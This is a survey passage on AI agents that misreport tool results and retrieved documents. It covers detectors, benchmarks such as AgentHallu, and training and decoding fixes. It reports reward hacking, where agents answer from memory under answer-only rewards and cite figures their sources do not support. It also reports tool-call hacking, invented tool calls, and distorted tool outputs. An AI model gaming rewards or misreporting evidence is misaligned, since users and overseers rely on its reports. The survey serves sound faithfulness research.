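Another approach tests whether the answer depends on the documents. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, has a language model calculate how probable each sentence of a finished answer is, once with the documents in its input and once without. The score for a sentence is

gap = average over its tokens of [log *p*(token, with documents) − log *p*(token, without documents)]

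The model should assign "212" a high probability after "Class A closed at" when the price record is in its input. Without the record, 212 is one of many possible prices, so the gap between the two probabilities is large. A small or negative gap suggests that the documents don't support the sentence.

Bouke compared this test with other checkers on the same sentences. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a checker rates a randomly chosen unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing would score 0.5.

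| Method | RAGTruth (mixed tasks) | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short factual answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the documents | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| General entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| *MiniCheck* | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Model judge (14 billion parameters) | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

When a smaller model did the scoring, the removal test reached 0.717 on RAGTruth and used about 1/47 of the judge's computation. MiniCheck used more, about 1/28, but was much more accurate. The removal test is therefore most useful where no trained checker suits the language or subject.

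All the methods did worst on RAGBench. A model can often answer short factual questions from memory, so removing the passage changes little. Bouke also had to cut the documents short in about a quarter of these cases, which may have removed some of the evidence.

A large gap between a sentence's likelihood with and without the documents doesn't prove that the sentence is right. If an agent takes the figure from the wrong row and writes "Class A closed at 198 dollars", the sentence depends on the documents but misreports them. An unsupported sentence can also become less likely without the documents because it is about the same topic.

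### Where the answer came from

A claim can match its source without having come from it, as Wallat and colleagues found with citations, and checking whether the source supports the claim won't reveal this. For example, an agent that reports a price of 212 from memory is right if the tool also returned 212, but it will still report 212 if the price changes to 230 tomorrow. To find out where the number came from, a developer can replace the tool result with an invented value, as in *ToolFailBench*, and ask again.

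*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, a study from October 2026, applies a related test to 3,344 pairs of texts, each with one question. One text in each pair contains the key fact, and the other has it removed, replaced or blurred. The researchers told the models to use only the text and to say "I don't know" when it lacked the answer. The study covered 39 set-ups, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two.

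| Model | Correct with the fact (%) | Abstained without it (%) | Did both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 78.4 | 82.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 78.5 | 72.2 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 81.4 | 43.4 | 33.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 37.9 | 87.8 | 32.4 |

Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning would rank first in a test only with the fact present, while Olmo-3-7B would rank first in one only with the fact missing, because it abstains so often. Both did badly when they had to answer a question with the fact present and abstain on the same question with it missing. In 35 of the 39 set-ups, answering without the fact was a clearly more common error than abstaining with it.

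When models gave the correct answer without the key fact, the study counted this as leakage of stored knowledge. Some of those answers may instead have been lucky guesses or inferences from clues left in the text.

For 791 questions, the study also used a second version of the text, taken from the existing ConFiQA dataset, with the true fact replaced by a false one. Gemma-4-31B gave the answer stated in the text 85.5% of the time with the original fact and 42.1% of the time with the false one.

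These tests measure how a model usually behaves. They are less useful for checking a single answer given to a real user, because each changed record requires another run, and an agent's wording or choices can vary between runs even when the record stays the same.

### Finding the faulty step in a long run

In a long run, the final answer may be wrong because of an error many steps earlier. In *AgentHallu*, Liu and colleagues asked 13 models to read whole runs, decide whether the result was wrong and name the step responsible, which they defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right result. Of the 693 runs, 443 had a wrong result.

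Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, naming the right step in 41.1% of the faulty runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. The task is also hard for people, as the annotators initially agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more.

For errors in tool use, the five proprietary models found the faulty step in only 11.6% of runs on average, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found it in 19.4%. That category excludes misreports, and the closest one to them is retrieval errors, where Gemini 2.5 Pro found the faulty step in 45.1% of 82 runs. In 46 of the 82, the agent had misrepresented retrieved text in a summary.

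Showing the run to GPT-5 one step at a time raised its accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% but more than tripled the tokens it had to read. All these scores probably understate how well models would do on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues kept only runs that four models had disagreed on. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and scored misreports separately, under the name "perception hallucination". In these cases, an agent calls the right tool but misinterprets, omits or distorts the result. For example, a database gives an author's ID as 5 and the agent reports it as 8. The researchers used language models to insert one error into each of a set of real runs, then mixed the altered runs with an equal number of clean ones.

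| Type of inserted error | Faulty runs detected (%) | First faulty turn identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misread or distorted tool result | 83.9 | 51.6 |
| Wrong tool call | 82.4 | 51.4 |
| Faulty planning | 73.3 | 45.5 |

These averages across models overstate how well the models did, because the models also raised many false alarms. The best overall accuracy was 72.4% on English runs, by GPT-5.4, and 64.6% on Chinese runs, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average accuracy was about 68% on English runs and 51% on Chinese runs, and guessing would score 50% on either. Since the models caught around 80% of the faulty runs, they must have wrongly flagged at least four in ten of the clean ones.

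Inserted errors are also an imperfect substitute for natural ones. Models' accuracy on the English runs hardly correlated with their accuracy on the natural errors in *AgentHallu* (0.17), although the shares of faulty runs they caught in the two tests correlated strongly (0.87). Two small models that Qiu and colleagues trained on inserted errors improved on the researchers' own test but got worse on the *AgentHallu* runs.

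### How often a flag is right

False alarms become a bigger problem when most answers are good. Suppose that 3% of an agent's answers are misreports, and that a checker catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the good answers. These numbers are invented, but they show what would happen to 1,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 misreports | 24 | 6 |
| 970 good answers | 97 | 873 |

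Only 24 of the 121 flags, about one in five, are correct. If half of the answers were misreports, as in a balanced benchmark, eight in nine of the same checker's flags would be correct.

The published counts for RT4CHART suggest that about 60% of the answers in its larger test contained an error, and that it wrongly flagged about 40% of the rest. If it flagged faulty and error-free answers at the same rates in a set where 3% were faulty, only about one in 15 of its flags would be correct.

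In the invented example, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more errors. If a checker caught all 30 misreports but wrongly flagged 10% of the good answers, only 24% of its flags would be correct. If it caught 24 misreports and wrongly flagged 1% of the good answers, 71% of its flags would be correct. The chance of a false alarm, like the chance of a misreport, grows with the number of claims in an answer.

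Blocking every flagged answer would lower the share of misreports that users see from 3% to about 0.7%, but it would also withhold 97 good answers for every 24 bad ones it stopped. That trade-off may be acceptable for drug doses but not for restaurant opening hours. If the system corrects answers automatically, a false alarm could also lead it to change a correct claim. Kaynar and colleagues' early monitor for tool failures often rejected correct answers.

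A second check on the flagged answers would remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first check and made independent mistakes, about 29 answers would remain flagged, and 19 of them would be misreports. Two language models are likely to misread some of the same sentences, so the improvement would probably be smaller. Combining a model judge with a program that compares values may work better than combining two models.

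Bouke recommends the removal test for deciding which answers a person should review first, and warns that a filter that silently removes flagged statements can remove correct ones. Showing the evidence makes the review quicker. For example, if an answer claims that class B closed at 189 and the screen also shows the record, which gives 198, the user can see at once that the flag is right.

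## Can training or decoding keep answers faithful?

A checker catches a misreport only after the model has written it. Developers can also try to prevent misreports by changing how they train the model or how the software picks each token. Some kinds of training may contribute to misreports.

### A reward for right answers

Many search agents are trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually depends on whether the final answer matches an answer key. An agent that ignores the retrieved documents and answers correctly from memory therefore gets full marks.

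*Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for cases where an agent earns high rewards for well-formed tool calls and right answers, although its behaviour doesn't depend on what the tools return. A faulty answer key makes the problem worse because the reward then favours a wrong value, as in the answer thrashing that Anthropic observed.

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, measured the effect of rewarding only right answers on a medical search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. The agent searches guidelines, research abstracts and a database of drugs and medical concepts, then writes a list of claims with citations, followed by its answer. After learning from example runs, it answered 69.6% of exam-style questions correctly. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised accuracy to 74.6%, but the share of claims without a supporting citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

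In the researchers' example of how this could mislead a doctor, an agent recommends the right heart drug but cites a trial for a 38% reduction in cardiovascular events. The trial found 14%, and the agent supplied the 38% from memory. The 31.8% also includes claims with no citation, some of which the documents may support, so not every claim in it is a misreport of this kind.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the agent relied on its documents by replacing them with documents retrieved for other questions. Accuracy fell by about 8 points for the agent trained only on examples and by about 5 points for the one rewarded for right answers. The reward seems to have made the agent less dependent on its evidence. These drops are approximate because the original scores appear to come from the full benchmarks, and the scores with replaced documents from a sample of 800 questions.

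### Paying only for supported answers

Chen and colleagues then changed the reward so that a right answer earns credit only if the evidence supports every claim. A small entailment model scores each claim from 0 to 1 against the documents it cites. If any claim scores 0.7 or less, the agent gets no credit for a right answer and receives a penalty. The table shows the reward for four outcomes, assuming supported claims score 0.9 on average. It omits two smaller terms, which favour relevant searches and discourage long series of searches.

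| Final answer | Every claim supported | At least one claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.45 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 0.45 | −0.25 |

A wrong answer with good evidence now earns more than a right answer with an invented justification. With this reward, the share of uncited or unsupported claims fell to 4.7% without lowering accuracy, which was 75.1%. The share was 12.8% when the reward still included a bonus for supported claims but gave credit for right answers whether or not their claims were supported.

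GPT-5.5 judged the claims for these results. A different model had graded the agent during training, so the agent hadn't simply learned to satisfy that grader. Two physicians checked 300 claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them. However, the reward doesn't penalise omissions, so an agent could drop the word "provisional" from a price and still receive the full reward.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward faithful steps during the search. They first checked whether Search-R1, an existing search agent trained to give correct answers, made proper use of the results in the reasoning it wrote after each search. It did in 60.8% of cases. A version with an extra reward for correct formatting was slightly more accurate but did so in only 36.3% of cases, often going straight to the next search without discussing the documents it had just received.

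The researchers then added a reward of 0.05 for passing the check, compared with 1 for a right answer. They introduced it only after the model had gone through the training questions once. The pass rate rose to 69.7%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When the reward applied from the start, the pass rate reached 76.6% but accuracy was only 43.3%.

These gains are less certain than those in the medical study. The same model gave the reward and measured the pass rate, so the agent may partly have learned to produce what that model scores highly. In addition, the check applies to the agent's reasoning, and an agent can reason correctly about a document but then misstate it to the user.

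Rewards for individual steps can also backfire. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) trains agents that work with images. One version rewarded right answers and tool calls that suited the goal. Late in training, its score for tool calls kept rising while its score for right answers collapsed. The versions that also took account of the information the tools returned were stable.

### Training models to reason more

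In *The Reasoning Trap* (October 2025), Yin, Sha and colleagues found that training a model to reason can make it less reliable with tools. They wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an unsuitable one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that the necessary tool was missing.

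| Qwen2.5-7B | Failed with no tool (%) | Failed with an unsuitable tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| Trained to use tools without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 |
| Trained to reason, then use tools | 90.2 | 100.0 |

Failure rates also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on school mathematics, without any tools. They conclude that reasoning itself is most closely associated with the problem. But the model trained to reason also learned its tool tasks much better than the one trained without reasoning, scoring 0.45 against 0.28. Some of the difference in the table may come from a greater tendency to call tools.

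The study is only indirect evidence about misreporting, because it measures calls to missing or unsuitable tools, and the model never received a correct result that it could misreport. A model that readily invents tools may also be more likely to alter a tool's output, but this experiment can't show that.

Such a habit has been hard to remove. When no tool was available, an instruction not to use unlisted tools lowered the failure rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, lowered it to 55.8% but also lowered the score on the tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

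### Context-aware decoding

Developers can also leave the model as it is and change how software turns its scores into words, a step called decoding. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced an influential early method of this kind, context-aware decoding. At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the document or tool result in its input and once without. The software combines the two scores:

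adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × score with context − *a* × score without context

The number *a* sets the strength of the correction, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose the tool returned 212, the model learned 187 in training, and *a* is 0.5.

| Next token | Score with the tool result | Score without it | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 (tool value) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.0 = 3.0 |
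| 187 (stored value) | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.8 |

Ordinary decoding slightly favours 187. The correction penalises 187 because the model would have given it a high score anyway, so the model chooses 212 instead. If these were the only two options, the probability of 212 would rise from 45% to 77%.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, which pairs questions with passages in which a random name or other entity replaces the true answer. With *a* set to 1, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. It also improved on the unaltered passages, from 23.8% to 34.0%. Newer models follow a passage much more often without the method, so they have less to gain from it.

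The formula corrects for stored beliefs but not for misreading. Suppose a record lists prices of 212 for class A shares and 198 for class B, and the model has memorised neither. The two prices then have equal scores without context, which cancel out, so the correction multiplies the gap between their scores with context by 1.5. If the model already favoured the class B price when asked about class A, the correction makes that error more likely.

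*FaithfulRAG* reports error counts that fit this pattern. It counts how often models kept their stored answer and how often they took a wrong answer from the passage, and it compares ordinary answers with those from a prompt that tells the model to follow the passage and from a related decoding method.

| Method | Kept stored answer, MuSiQue / SQuAD (%) | Took a wrong answer from the passage, MuSiQue / SQuAD (%) |
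|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.6 / 16.4 | 5.2 / 7.1 |
| Prompt | 9.0 / 9.0 | 6.4 / 14.1 |
| Decoding | 7.3 / 9.0 | 14.3 / 16.4 |

The decoding method roughly halved the errors from stored answers, but the combined rate of both kinds of error rose from 18.8% to 21.6% on MuSiQue and from 23.5% to 25.4% on SQuAD.

### A bonus for words in the source

A successor, *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, April 2026), adds a bonus to the score of every token that appears in the source text. The idea comes from watermarking, which slightly favours certain words so that software can later recognise AI-written text.

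The simplest version uses a fixed bonus. A second version makes the bonus larger when the source changes the model's predictions more. A third also gives more of the bonus to tokens that the model is attending to or that are closer in meaning to the rest of the source.

The researchers tested three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on summarizing news and answering questions from supplied passages. The passages agree with what the model learned in training in NQ-Synth and contradict it in NQ-Swap. The table compares the third version with context-aware decoding and with AdaCAD, a variant that adjusts the correction's strength automatically.

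| Model and test | Context-aware decoding (%) | AdaCAD (%) | Context-Fidelity Boosting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, agreement | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.1 |
| Llama2-13B, agreement | 47.9 | 39.7 | 64.0 |
| Llama3-8B, agreement | 66.8 | 48.4 | 73.4 |
| Mistral-7B, conflict | 50.1 | 73.8 | 35.7 |
| Llama2-13B, conflict | 44.9 | 74.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama3-8B, conflict | 58.5 | 86.5 | 32.4 |

The new method does best when the passage matches the model's stored value and worst when the two conflict. Judging by the formulas, this may be because the bonus raises the score of 212 but leaves the score of 187 unchanged, so the model can still output 187 if that value's score is high enough. Context-aware decoding lowers the stored value's score directly.

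The bonus did help with summaries. On one set of news articles, Llama3-8B scored up to 66.9 with the bonus on an automatic measure of factual consistency, compared with 45.8 with context-aware decoding. Human raters gave the method 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.82 for context-aware decoding and 4.03 for AdaCAD. The main comparisons don't include ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much a developer would gain by adding any of the three methods.

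### Training on swapped facts

Another approach is to train models on passages that contradict what they know, much as *ToolFailBench* tests them with invented values. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 such training examples in *Faithfulness-QA*.

Their software finds the name, place, date or number that answers a question and replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type, drawn from a bank of 76,953 entities. In a text about Lourdes, for instance, the Virgin Mary appears to Kiyomori instead of Saint Bernadette, so the model should answer "Kiyomori". About 57% of the original questions yielded a usable example, and most of the rest failed because the answer wasn't a recognisable name, date or number.

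Some examples are odd. One passage places Amritsar in Illinois and mentions the "Amritsar White Sox". In another published example, the passage still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives, but the answer labelled as faithful is Sri Lanka. The error may be only in the paper, but if the dataset contains it too, the example would teach a model to contradict its source. An automatic check of 200 examples found no faults, but all 200 came from the half of the dataset that doesn't include the Maldives example.

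Ju and colleagues list the data, the software and the entity bank as their contributions, but no trained model. The dataset can therefore be used to test this kind of training, but it doesn't show that the training works.

### Training models to copy

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, did train models, and needed far less data. They had compared six models and found that those that copied more of their source text wrote less unsupported content, so they designed prompts that make a model answer with sentences from the source. The strictest prompt allows only whole sentences in a new order, another allows short linking phrases, and the loosest has the model revise its answer until it copies enough.

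On DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), the loosest prompt averaged 88.9 on two automatic support checkers, compared with 74.6 for a prompt that asked for citations. However, a copied sentence will nearly always pass such a checker, even if it doesn't answer the question.

The researchers then used preference training to teach smaller models to copy from the passage when answering. They generated several answers to each of only 365 questions with passages, and trained the models to prefer the answers that copied. On FaithEval, a test with passages that contain false statements, the copy-trained Llama-3-8B gave the passage's answer 92.8% of the time. The best earlier method in the comparison, which had used 18,000 examples, did so 80.2% of the time, and ParamMute 68.5%.

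The FaithEval comparison favours the copy-trained models because 241 of their training questions came from FaithEval. The researchers removed those questions from the test, but the remaining ones are similar. On ConFiQA, another test set, the copy-trained Llama-3-8B still beat ParamMute, scoring 83.6% against 74.4% on the simplest questions.

### Comparing facts before answering

*FaithfulRAG*, from June 2025, leaves both the model and the decoding unchanged. It has the model state its own beliefs first, so that it can compare them with the passage:

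1. The model lists what someone would need to know to answer the question, writes a short text from memory and extracts separate facts from it.
2. Software splits the passage into pieces and selects those closest in meaning to the model's facts.
3. The model drafts an answer from these pieces and judges whether they are sufficient.
4. If they aren't, it adds material from the full passage and reasons through the question again.

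This procedure raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on altered SQuAD passages from 69.5% to 86.3%, compared with 71.2% for context-aware decoding. On unaltered passages, it raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.6%, while context-aware decoding lowered it to 91.1%. The gains varied between models. Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 75.2% to 78.0% on altered MuSiQue passages, where a simple prompt did slightly better.

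Much of the benefit seems to come from making the model check and revise its draft, and the comparison of facts may matter less. Leaving out the list of necessary knowledge lowered the score by 1.1 points on average, and leaving out the text written from memory lowered it by 1.9. Replacing the final reasoning procedure with a plain prompt that placed the selected pieces before the passage lowered the score by 22.2 points.

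### Obedience to false text

A model trained to follow its documents may also follow false ones. Most of these studies can't measure that risk because they count repeating a false document as a success. The copy-trained Llama's 92.8% score on FaithEval is the rate at which it gave a false answer from the passage. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reproduce incorrect sources word for word. Agents already adopt altered search results more often than not, so more training of this kind could make them easier to mislead.

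In the same study, however, copying worked well when the passage was correct. Average accuracy across three models and four sets of unaltered passages rose from 90.3% to 95.7%. This result supports using the method with a trusted database, but not with open web search.

A more informative test in the medical study shows that the agent trained to support its claims depends more on its tools than the agent trained only on right answers. When irrelevant documents replaced the right ones, its accuracy fell by about 17 points, compared with about 5 for the other agent. With no documents at all, it answered 54.6% of the questions correctly, while the other agent answered 67.8% correctly.

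The replacement documents were off topic, though, not false, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would accept a convincing error. It also scored only the choice of answer, so an agent that correctly told the user "these documents don't address the question" might still have lost points.

*FaithfulRAG* reports a similar test on RealtimeQA, where some passages are irrelevant to the question. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 81.4%, so the procedure seems to help a model handle irrelevant text. On the altered passages, however, an answer was again counted as correct when it followed a false statement.

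The reward in *MedAgent-R1* scores the cited claims and the final answer separately, which partly separates reporting a document from believing it. An agent could cite a faulty document accurately, reject it and still earn full credit for the right answer. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether training on false documents would teach the agent to do this.

### Search agents and supplied passages

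Only two of the methods with measured gains in faithfulness come from experiments in which the model ran its own searches.

| Method | Setting | Test with bad documents |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for supported claims | Medical search agent | Irrelevant documents |
| Reward for faithful steps | Wikipedia search agent | Ordinary Wikipedia text only |
| Context-aware decoding | Supplied passages | False passages, where obedience counts as success |
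| Context-Fidelity Boosting | Supplied passages | False passages, where obedience counts as success |
| Copy-paste training | Supplied passages | False passages, where obedience counts as success |
| Fact comparison | Supplied passages | Some irrelevant passages, and false ones where obedience counts as success |

Both search agents used models with about 7 billion parameters, although Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model. Neither agent had to report data such as a share price, a bank balance or a list of a hundred flights. For long tables, it is still safer to send the data directly to the user than to have the model copy it, since none of these methods guarantees an exact copy.

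The decoding methods also need the model's score for every possible token, which companies that offer models over the internet often don't provide. Their customers can't retrain the model freely either, but they can still use the copy-paste prompts or *FaithfulRAG*, which need only ordinary access. Each answer then takes several model calls instead of one.
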